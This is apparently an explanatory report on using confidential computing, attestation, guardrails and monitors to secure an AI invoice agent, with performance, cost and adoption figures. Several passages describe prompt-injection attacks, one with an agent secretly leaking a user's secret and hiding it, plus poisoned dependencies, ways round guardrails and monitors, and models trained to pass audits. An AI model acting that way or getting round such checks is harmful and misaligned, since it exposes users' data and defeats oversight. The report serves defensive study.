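An auditor who runs the same language model on the same invoice may get a different answer, even if both runs execute correctly, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that a signed hash still ties one particular answer to one attested machine. To reproduce that answer, the auditor would also need the state of the random number generator and an identical numerical setup.

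### A forged invoice without hidden instructions

A model that never obeyed instructions in an email would prevent the theft above, but it would not make the agent's conduct good. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and treats untrusted text only as data. Both have the task of paying the invoice in Bob's latest email. The real agent also obeys whatever the invoice tells it:

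| Hidden instruction | Could the reference agent do the same? | Does it count as a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice names Mallory as payee | No |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, it makes one payment | Yes |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, it never deletes anything | Yes |

An attacker can get the payment without a hidden instruction by writing "Mallory" in the payee field, which works even on the perfectly disciplined agent. The company can prevent this only with information from outside the invoice, such as a list of suppliers and their bank details.

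Dongol also analyses EchoLeak, an attack in which an email instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image. When the user's software fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. A rule about permitted addresses might have caught the leak, but a rule about which kinds of action were normal would not have, because Copilot's answers often contained images.

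### Poisoned before the measurement

An attacker can also corrupt the program before anyone measures it. Suppose the company's developer writes the invoice agent with a coding assistant that reaches its model through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. Xie and colleagues describe how a malicious router can change an install command so that it fetches a different package with a nearly identical name. The agent works in tests, and the company approves its hash. The key broker then receives an accurate measurement that matches the approved hash, and releases the mailbox token to a program that contains the attacker's code.

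Reproducible builds do not protect against a bad package, since everyone who rebuilds the agent with that package gets the same bad program. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues for fixing every dependency by its hash, which limits the problem to files that an auditor can inspect.

Coding agents may make the inspection easier. Xie and colleagues built a router whose protected part has 851 lines of code, planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two ordinary coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This result is encouraging for a small program, but an invoice agent with a PDF reader and dozens of libraries is far larger.

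### Proof that a guardrail ran

Developers often add a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks the ones it considers harmful. Someone who uses the agent over the internet can't tell whether the advertised guardrail is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with an AWS Nitro Enclave:

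1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts it in the enclave, which measures both.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The agent itself remains secret and unmeasured, but its inputs, answers and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper.
3. For each message, the enclave signs a document with the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer.
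4. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code, recomputes the hash and checks AWS's signature.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which they also ran as a chat bot on Telegram. One guardrail used the model Llama Guard 3 to flag unsafe content, and another used Loki, a fact-checking tool that searches the web.

They then acted as a dishonest developer, altering a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's check detected every change. These tests show that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but they did not include any attempt to fool the guardrail.

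| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary machine | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer, safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer, factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Making a proof took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The enclave's machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one. It was also much larger, because the enclave keeps the guardrail's whole runtime in memory. The ratio mostly reflects this difference in size, so it is a poor measure of what protection would cost on equal machines.

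The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 0.54 (the share of unsafe content that it caught). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A user could therefore hold valid proof that a filter ran even though the filter misses 46 of every 100 unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. A malicious developer can test inputs against the open-source guardrail until something gets past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and skip the check. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only text prompts from the developer, not code.

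The tested version has another gap, because the agent's own model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 both ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called them over the internet. The proof shows that the wrapper asked for a verdict and how it was programmed to respond, but not which model gave the verdict. It still provides a narrow but useful guarantee that a developer who advertises this guardrail has not quietly left it out.

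### Checking actions against the job

A filter for toxic text would probably miss the stolen invoices anyway, because an ordinary invoice isn't offensive. Rules about actions suit the mailbox better. *Trident* (2026) gives an example policy for a company's office agent, under which the agent may exchange mail only with colleagues and suppliers on file, and may pay a supplier on file at most $5,000. An administrator writes this policy before the agent starts, so the company can include it in the measurement. The policy would block both the forwarding and the payment to Mallory.

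In *Trident*, a language model also writes a narrower policy for each task. Nobody can approve that policy's hash in advance, but measured code can keep the policy within the administrator's limits.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system designed for research supercomputers that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs. (The router by Xie and colleagues, also called AEGIS, is a different system.) Each agent gets a profile of its authorised job, which lists the files, tools and network addresses it may use and limits how much data it may send. Every second, a monitor attached to the operating system's kernel signs a record of what the agent opened, ran and contacted. A central verifier compares the record with the profile and can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

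In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, typically after half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. Stopping an attack at that point would protect most of the company's invoices, but a typical access token fits into 519 bytes and could already have been sent.

The other results are weaker than they appear. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but if the actions were independent, that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 7%. Li and colleagues describe AEGIS as enforcing limits rather than recognising known attacks, yet in their controlled tests it detected only three of the four attacks without its library of known injection patterns. Because the monitor can read addresses and amounts of data but not the contents of encrypted traffic, it might not detect an agent that forwards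 invoices through the approved mail server within its data limit.

Ordinary software signs this evidence, with no hardware backing, despite the paper's title. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler can be trusted. An intruder who controls the kernel could falsely report that the agent behaved well. Running the kernel and monitor in a confidential VM would let the verifier confirm that the right monitor had started. It would also protect the monitor from the host, but not from malware that later takes over the kernel.

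### Records for a later investigation

If the rules fail, the company will want to know which email caused the theft and how many invoices were stolen. Sokolov defines an action evidence package as a signed record of what the agent did, who authorised it, which tools it used and what happened, with each entry linked to the previous ones. Its weakness, as Sokolov notes, is that the agent's own software writes the record, so the evidence comes from the software under suspicion.

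Sokolov therefore joins each record to a TPM quote and gives one verdict on the action and one on the platform. The action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform is attested, contested (its measurements do not match) or expired (its evidence is out of date). The most revealing combination is an authorised action on a contested platform, where the record shows no problem but the machine was not running the declared software. Sokolov's experiment with an emulated TPM, described earlier, varied only the platform verdict and used an invented action record.

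For the stolen invoices, the pair would be authorised and attested unless the company's policy forbade forwarding. The package helps reconstruct what happened, but it cannot make up for a rule missing from the policy.

The record is also only as reliable as the program that writes it, so that program must be measured and protected from the agent. Omega, the platform for running agents in one confidential VM, does this. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, its software logs each model call, tool call and policy decision in protected memory and returns the relevant entries with every result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists binding log entries to attested execution as an open gap. If the agent works with another company's agent, the two logs must also match, and Otsuka and colleagues report that no standard for this has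 been widely adopted.

### Audits of the model

Another approach is to test the model in advance and prove that the tested model is the one in use. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a method that also lets the model's owner and the auditor keep secrets from each other:

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and test code.
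2. The TEE runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, the questions and the code. It publishes this in a transparency log.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE checks that the loaded model has the audited hash. It returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

This adds evidence of model identity, and some evidence of quality, to the code identity that attestation normally provides. The user still has to trust the TEE's manufacturer (AWS for the prototype) and the auditor's choice of test.

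The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because Nitro Enclaves did not support GPUs. It answered 51.4% of questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. According to Schnabl and colleagues' table, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. They report a ratio of 21.7, which matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. *PAL*M* (2026) extends this kind of proof to machines that combine processors and GPUs, and covers operations such as fine-tuning and chat sessions.

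A correctly executed audit can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied audits that use cryptographic proofs instead of TEEs. It showed that a model owner who knows the test questions can craft the training data so that an honestly trained model passes. One such model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The paper recommends using test data that is independent of the model and its training data.

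The same attack would work on an audit inside a TEE, since the hardware would sign the 99% result. Attestable audits can keep the questions secret, which helps, but the prototype used public benchmarks. Even when nobody cheats, a test of a model does not cover the invoice agent, which adds a prompt, tools and access to a mailbox.

### Secrecy against supervision

The confidential VM prevents the cloud provider from reading the invoices, so the provider's security staff cannot notice that an agent is sending the invoices out. Model developers have a similar conflict, because they want to detect misuse without reading their customers' data.

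Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In August 2026, OpenAI was instead testing Private Safety Processing, an automated system for customers whose data it does not retain. OpenAI says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, so the system checks related interactions for patterns. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that, as an exception, OpenAI may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

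Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, object that even a restricted signal carries information about the user and may reveal more than intended. Their system, CORDE, follows a rule they call "confine or declare". User data stays inside the confidential VM unless the measured program first declares exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The program must record this declaration in a ledger in a separate TEE and wait for the ledger to confirm the entry before sending the data.

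A provider could try to cheat by running two genuine ledgers, recording the disclosure in one and showing the user the other. Both would pass attestation, so CORDE ties the program to one ledger's public key, and the user checks for the same key when reading the records.

In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to a "verification" address without mentioning it. The agent did so and told the user only the opening hours. But the ledger recorded the outgoing request, including the secret. A second agent inside the protected system then traced the leak to the web page and gave the provider a report that left the secret out.

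On 723 tasks, the ledger raised the average time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The percentage is low partly because the tasks were slow. One declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which would add 43% to a 100-millisecond tool call. All 13,402 tool requests in the test matched a ledger entry.

CORDE would have shown the company which invoices had left, if somebody read the ledger, but would not have kept them from leaving. Users also have to trust the TEE hardware, the model server and whoever reviewed the code. A provider could hide a secret in an innocent-looking declared message. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the message stays on record.

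*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) has the monitoring service check an agent's actions under homomorphic encryption, so secrecy doesn't rely on a TEE. The service never sees the actions, but it can see when requests arrive.

### The case for attested monitoring, and the objections

Gloria Z argues that privacy and the prevention of misuse are compatible if the checks are part of the measured program:

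1. The operator builds safety filters, access rules and logging into the same program that handles the users' requests.
2. Outsiders can examine that program and calculate its hash.
3. Attestation shows that this program is running, unaltered.

An auditor can therefore confirm, without reading any requests, that those sent to that program go through the checks. The same method could show that a government is not using a model for surveillance. It is also more realistic than a system designed only for regulators, because it would build on products that companies already sell to customers who want privacy.

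Much depends on the second step, because a monitor can be present and measured but still perform poorly, as Llama Guard 3 did. Publishing the monitor also lets attackers test their attacks against it. Publishing only its hash would prevent that, but then outsiders could not judge how well the monitor works. This dilemma is worst for filters that classify content by its likely meaning. It matters less for simple rules, since an attacker gains little from reading that the agent may never send mail.

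Gloria Z also points out that an operator can start a second virtual machine without the monitor. The first machine's reports remain valid and contain no information about the second. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hidden 1% could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a training limit in one proposed treaty. The objection is much weaker for the mailbox. A developer can secretly train a model without a token, but an agent needs one to open the mail, and the broker can refuse it to any version without the monitor.

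Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can audit so little of the hardware. For example, whoever can certify a chip maker's attestation keys could produce valid reports for a monitor that isn't running. A company might accept that risk for invoices, but rival governments checking a treaty probably would not, especially if the chip maker is based in one of their countries.

Some supervision also requires human review. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems. If a customer disputes an alert, someone may have to read the conversation. OpenAI's *Teen safety freedom and privacy* promises features that keep data private even from its employees, but reserves human review for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. The measured program would have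 to contain these exceptions, so that users could see when it lets a person read their data.

The company with the invoice agent has an easier task, because it owns the data and writes the monitor. Besides setting the limits on addresses and actions described earlier, the company can have the measured program send its log to a server it controls. It should also request a read-only token from the mail server, if one is available. The mail server would then reject any attempt to forward the invoices, even if the monitor had a bug.

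## What it costs to run

Protecting the invoice agent makes programs run more slowly, may require a more expensive or larger rented machine, depends on hardware that is not available everywhere, and requires engineers to build and maintain the attestation system. The slowdown hardly affects an agent that opens a mailbox every few minutes, so this company will probably spend the most on engineering. A company that serves a language model to thousands of users would have to rent more GPUs to make up for a 15% slowdown.

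### Where the slowdowns arise

Memory encryption alone adds little overhead. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that matrix arithmetic ran 0.77% slower in an SEV-SNP virtual machine. That program keeps its data in memory and rarely calls the operating system, so it avoids the steps that add more overhead.

One of these steps is the exit, in which a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, for example when a processor core runs out of work and goes to sleep. With TDX, Intel's module saves and hides the machine's state before the hypervisor takes over, then restores it afterwards. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) compared 15 short cloud functions in confidential and ordinary virtual machines. Several functions that mostly computed or used the disk slowed by only a few per cent. An image-recognition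 function slowed the most, because cores kept going to sleep while its threads waited for each other. In one test it took 347.8 ms in a confidential VM and 201.4 ms in an ordinary one. When the researchers kept idle cores awake, the times fell to 31.8 and 30.8 ms. Keeping cores awake wastes processor time, so using fewer threads is often better.

With a GPU, the slow part is the connection to the processor. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but that copying data to it slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second. Commands to the GPU also take longer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 12 extra microseconds per command on a B200. Their model server sent about 185 commands for each step, in which it produced one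 token for every request in the batch:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step

Protection added 2.2 ms to a step that took 4.5 ms without it, an increase of about half. If a larger batch stretched the unprotected step to 15 ms, 2.2 ms would add only about 15%. Software can also remove most of the delay by sending the commands together.

Network traffic also slows. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports that large transfers slowed from 145 to 102 gigabits per second under SEV-SNP. Jin and colleagues attribute the delays in their guardrail test to encryption and to the proxies that carry a Nitro Enclave's network traffic.

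Most of this overhead is a fixed amount per exit, command or message, so it adds proportionally less to a long model computation than to a series of small tool calls. In *OpenPcc*, protection increased the time to first token by 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt, but by less than 1% for 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each.

Few researchers have timed whole agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports that agents on the Omega platform took 7% longer per turn on a set of web tasks than agents in ordinary virtual machines. But Omega saves time by running all its agents in one virtual machine, so protection alone probably adds more than 7%. Abdollahi and colleagues report a slowdown of at most 5.15% for AgenTEE, but that figure covers only calls to the model.

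### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Two independent studies cover the most common setups. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran models on Intel processors without a GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented H100 for Mozilla's Anonym. Yin and Wang work at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential AI. Both companies sell confidential computing.

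| Hardware | Model and workload | Baseline | Cost in speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with TDX | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | Ordinary VM | 3–7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel processor with TDX | Image-recognition function | Ordinary VM | 73% longer, or 3% with idle cores awake | Niroula and colleagues |
| AMD processor with SEV-SNP | Image-recognition function | Ordinary VM | About 10% | Niroula and colleagues |
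| One H100, TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | Same machine type, unprotected | 15% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | Same machine type, unprotected | 17% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens out | Same server and gateway, unprotected | 4% less throughput (median) | *OpenPcc* |
| One H100, SEV-SNP | Models with 3 and 32 billion parameters, 256 tokens in, 48 out | Same type of GPU, unprotected | 22% (small model), 0.3% (large) | Biderman and colleagues |
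| One B300, TDX | Qwen3.6-27B, text generation | Unprotected | 13% less throughput | Yin and Wang (vendor) |
| One B200, TDX | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | Same server, unprotected | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| Four B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | Same server, unprotected | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | Same server, unprotected | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
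| Eight B200s, TDX | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Same server, unprotected | 13% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |

Performance losses on single GPUs range from almost nothing to 39%, and much of the difference comes from software. Yin and Wang changed one scheduling setting on the B300 and raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. Asad and Grunseid got the loss on a single B200 below 1% with modified software. They measured that result on a model with 72 billion parameters and the 34–39% loss on one with 8 billion. Fixed overhead matters less for larger models, so model size may explain part of the improvement.

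The percentage loss can be larger on faster hardware. In another test by Yin and Wang, the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 took less time to do the GPU's own work but the delays did not shrink.

Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. These waiting times mostly reflect a growing queue, because they sent 10 Mistral requests per second to a GPU that completed at most 1.54 per second in their other test. An agent on a lightly loaded server would not face that queue. Their throughput figures are more useful, as is their advice to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity at first and then test with real traffic.

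The losses on several GPUs are low only when answers are long. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers from 2,048 tokens to 256, the loss on eight GPUs rose from about 1% to 14%. Agents often ask a model for short answers, such as the name of the next tool, so a company should test with its own agent's traffic before relying on the 3% figure.

### Starting up

A confidential VM starts slowly because the processor has to encrypt and measure its initial memory. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports that one takes about 8.3 seconds to boot, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary VM. Stripped-down designs boot in around a third of a second, according to a comparison in *Reducio* (2026).

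Attestation also takes time. On Omega, it took 25.5 seconds in total: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent's own code. Loading a large model can take longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the default software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

These delays hardly matter for the invoice agent because it starts once and runs for weeks, but they would matter a lot if the company started a new confidential VM for every invoice.

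### Larger machines and higher prices

Confidential VMs can also need more memory. An ordinary hypervisor can keep a single copy of pages that are identical across virtual machines, but it can't do this when each machine encrypts its memory with a different key. Niroula and colleagues ran a trivial function in four virtual machines, which used 2.3 GB with sharing and 5.2 GB when they were confidential. Four copies of the function in a single virtual machine needed only 1.1 GB. Sharing a virtual machine is safe for copies of one agent that trust each other, but not for agents that must keep secrets from one another.

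The prices from the guardrail test can't be compared fairly because the machines were different sizes. On Google Cloud, a company can compare prices for the same machine type with and without protection, because both c3-standard-4 and n2d-standard-4 can be rented either way.

It then has to adjust the hourly price for lost throughput:

cost ratio = price ratio × (ordinary throughput / confidential throughput)

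For Mistral-7B on the H100, throughput was 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it. At the same hourly price, each token would cost 1.177 times as much with protection. If the provider also added an illustrative 10% surcharge, each token would cost 1.10 × 1.177 ≈ 1.29 times as much. The invoice agent's machine is idle most of the time, so the company would pay any surcharge but lose nothing to lower throughput.

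### What a company can rent

The researchers used these cloud machines:

| Provider and type | Size | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud c3-standard-4 | 4 virtual cores, 16 GB | Intel TDX |
| Google Cloud n2d-standard-4 | 4 virtual cores, 16 GB | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Google Cloud a3-highgpu-1g | 26 virtual cores, 234 GB, one H100 | Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode |
| Azure ND H100 v5 | H100 | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode |
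| AWS m5.xlarge | Large enough for the guardrail's enclave | Nitro Enclave |

Machines for the agent program alone are fairly easy to find, but needing a GPU limits the choice. According to Wang and colleagues, Google Cloud offers the confidential H100 only in the a3-highgpu-1g type, which has one GPU with 80 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs 140 GB, so it would not fit without compression. Wang and colleagues rented their machine in a United States zone, us-central1-a. A company that has to keep its invoices in Europe needs to check which machine types are available in each region before designing a system around one.

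Newer GPUs can be assigned to a confidential VM in larger groups. NVIDIA's 580 series drivers limited a confidential VM to one B200, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight with a 595 series driver. Yin and Wang found that the GPUs in a B300 server can be assigned to confidential VMs in groups of one, two, four or eight, though they had to return the server before they could repeat one of their main results. The customer still cannot attest the host software that connects the GPUs in a group.

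TPM-based attestation needs no special hardware in the cloud. An ordinary virtual machine with a vTPM already has an endorsement key, boot registers and an event log, and it runs at full speed because its memory is not encrypted. A company still has to enrol each machine, collect quotes, find reference values and act on the results, for example with Keylime. vTPM attestation may be enough for a company that trusts its cloud provider and mainly fears outsiders.

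### How often to attest

The time attestation adds depends on how often the agent attests. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls while working through a month's invoices, and five of them are payments. If each proof takes about 103 ms to make and check, as Jin and colleagues measured, one proof per call would add about 5 seconds in total, while proofs for only the payments would add about half a second.

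| When the agent attests | Proofs | Added time | What the proofs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.1 s | The approved program was running when the session began |
| At the start and before each payment | 6 | 0.6 s | The approved program also requested each payment |
| At every tool call | 50 | 5.1 s | The approved program made every call and received every answer |
| At the end, with a hash of all the calls | 1 | 0.1 s | The record of all 50 calls is genuine, but any bad payment has already gone out |

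Fifty proofs at 100 ms each add five seconds, which is tolerable if a model has to run before each call. Omega needed 1.67 seconds for a typical model request, so 50 requests take 84 seconds and the proofs add about 6%. If a tool answers in 100 ms without a model, one proof per call doubles the time.

A proof that also covers a GPU takes much longer. In *OpenPcc* it took about two seconds, so 50 would add more than a minute and a half. The system therefore reuses each result for a number of requests, N:

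time per request = 2,032 ms / N + 1.5 ms

At 100 requests, this comes to about 22 ms per request. In exchange, a client may rely on a result up to five minutes old.

Attesting at the start and before each payment suits the invoice agent best, since a wrong payment does more harm than a wrong search. Even 50 proofs would not reveal malware that stays in the approved program's memory.

### What the team has to build

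Forough and colleagues find no established framework that covers an agent from end to end, so a small team has to assemble one. Hosted services can take over most of the work on the verifier and the key broker, but much less of the rest. The tasks come in roughly this order:

1. **Fixed image.** The team puts the operating system, the agent and its libraries into one image that does not change while it runs. *OpenPcc* also removes remote login, the command shell and the package manager, so that nobody can alter a running machine. Hosted services can supply a base system, but the team has to package its own agent.

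2. **Reference values.** The team calculates the image's expected measurement and gets the firmware values from the cloud provider or the manufacturer. NVIDIA's service removes the GPU part of this work.

3. **Verifier.** A hosted service such as Intel Trust Authority can check the evidence, but the team still has to set the policy.

4. **Key broker.** A hosted key service that understands attestation can store the mailbox credential and release tokens, as long as the feared attacker does not run it. The team writes the rules about which agent may have which token.

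5. **Updates.** The team approves each new image before the first machine starts it, then withdraws approval from the old one when the last machine has switched. The provider may also update its firmware on its own schedule, so the broker needs the new values in time. A hosted verifier can keep the manufacturers' certificates current, but it can't judge a new version of the agent.

6. **Debugging.** Nobody can inspect the agent's memory from the host, and NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks. The team needs logs that contain no invoices or tokens, and an unprotected test copy with invented invoices on which to reproduce faults. Hosted services do little to help here.

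7. **Recovery.** When the broker refuses a token, the cause may be an attack, but it may also be a verifier outage or a firmware update that nobody approved. The team should decide in advance who investigates and how to return to the last approved image, because the temptation in an outage is to switch the check off. Timing helps too. If the agent renews its one-hour token after 30 minutes, the team has half an hour to fix a failed renewal before the agent loses access to the mailbox.

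## Who uses it and what holds others back

A confidential VM protects the mailbox token from a dishonest operator only if the key broker refuses the token when attestation fails. Figures on the use of confidential computing rarely separate companies that have the hardware from companies that rely on it in this way. A scale of five steps, each of which includes the ones before it, helps to tell them apart:

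| Step | What the company has done | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware present | Rented a machine whose processor supports confidential VMs | The operator can read the agent's memory as usual |
| Feature switched on | Asked for a confidential VM | The operator could start an ordinary one, and nobody would notice |
| Attestation produced | Had the machine sign reports | Nobody reads them |
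| Attestation checked | Set up a verifier with reference values | The check fails, someone gets an alert, and the agent gets the token anyway |
| Secrets withheld | Told the broker to refuse the token when the check fails | The approved program leaks the token, or someone defeats the hardware |

### The survey behind the 75% figure

The most widely quoted number comes from the market research firm IDC, which surveyed 600 IT leaders in July 2025. Bues (2025), in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*, gives their answers on how far their organisations had got with confidential computing:

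| Stage | Share |
|---|---|
| In production | 18.3% |
| Piloting or testing | 56.7% |
| Planning to deploy within 24 months | 18.7% |
| No plans | 6.3% |

The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) presented this as the headline finding that 75% of organisations "are adopting" the technology. By June 2026, *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), slides from an industry conference talk, had shortened it to 75% enterprise adoption. But three quarters of those organisations were only piloting or testing the technology. The white paper also calculates the figure in two ways. Its summary counts organisations that are using the technology in production or piloting it (18.3 + 56.7 = 75.0), while its conclusion counts those piloting or planning to use it (56.7 + 18.7 = 75.4), which leaves out organisations already using it in production.

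The sample favours likely users. All the respondents help to specify or develop systems that process confidential or regulated data every week. Half of them work in finance, healthcare or government, where 37%, 29% and 21% reported production use, compared with 8% in all other industries. If those three sectors made up a fifth of the sample instead of half, the overall figure would be

0.2 × 29% + 0.8 × 8% ≈ 12%

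where 29% is the average of the three. The one-fifth share is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on whom IDC asked.

Some answers also look imprecise. Outside the three sectors, 24% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with confidential computing, but only 10% said their organisation had no plans for it. At least 14% therefore worked for organisations that were planning, testing or using a technology the respondents barely knew. But the survey may also have missed some real use, because it listed AWS Nitro Enclaves among the technologies "besides" confidential computing, and 62% said they were using or considering those.

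The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include hardware makers and cloud providers, paid for the study. Bues reports nothing about agent hosts, and few respondents seemed to have AI in mind. Only 12% ranked the general security of AI systems as a top priority, compared with 68% for protecting workloads from outside attackers.

An organisation that answered "in production" has switched the feature on, but the published results do not show how many of these organisations check an attestation report or withhold anything when a check fails. The 18.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share that did either in production.

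### What respondents found difficult

Respondents could name several challenges:

| Challenge | Share |
|---|---|
| Validating attestation chains of trust | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with few proven examples | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Lock-in, because cloud providers do it differently | 68.2% |
| Lack of standardisation | 62.2% |
| Loss of computing performance | 21.3% |

The most common complaint is about checking attestation, which takes much more work than turning on a confidential VM. Far fewer people worry about performance, which fits the measurements for lightly loaded agents.

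Only 13.7% named enforcing policy on enclaves, which is close to the last step of the scale. Probably few organisations have got far enough to struggle with it, though the low figure could also mean that enforcement is easy. Bues expects the problem to become more prominent as adoption grows.

Confidential computing can fairly be called niche for AI agents, since public examples are scarce, although the Linux Foundation calls that label a misconception for the technology in general. The worry about lock-in is also justified. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* says that AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each handle isolation and attestation well inside their own clouds, but that there is no portable way to tie an attestation to an agent's identity across them. A company that wrote its broker for one provider's evidence would have to rewrite part of it to switch providers.

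The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, acknowledges some of these problems in *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, its reply to questions from the US standards institute about agent security. It says that attested TLS protocols vary significantly in quality, that standards for proving a GPU belongs to the same protected system as the virtual machine are incomplete, and that TEEs block many ordinary monitoring tools.

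### How much traffic goes through TEEs

An estimate of actual use is much lower than the survey's figure. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that run language models (inference providers). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, or 125 billion.

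This figure comes from one marketplace, and it leaves out Apple, Meta and anyone who rents a confidential VM directly. It also counts providers whose machines can produce attestations, whether or not customers check them, so the share of traffic that is actually verified is probably even lower.

Interest is much higher than use. *Fortanix Brings Confidential Computing to Kubernetes Pods* (Blake, 2026) cites a survey of 300 AI leaders commissioned by Fortanix, which sells confidential computing. In the survey, 93% were concerned about exposing prompts, models or data to infrastructure providers, and only 44% were very confident that their data was protected while a model processed it.

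### Consumer services and AI laboratories

Consumer services have gone furthest on the scale, because one company writes both the server software and the app that checks it. Apple's devices and the WhatsApp app refuse to send data to a server that fails the check, without any action by users. In November 2025, Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own AI chips. Google released a summary of an audit by NCC Group but initially no source code, so outsiders had less to examine than with Apple's system. According to *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud machines with Intel and NVIDIA protection, which would mean Apple no longer makes all the hardware its users rely on.

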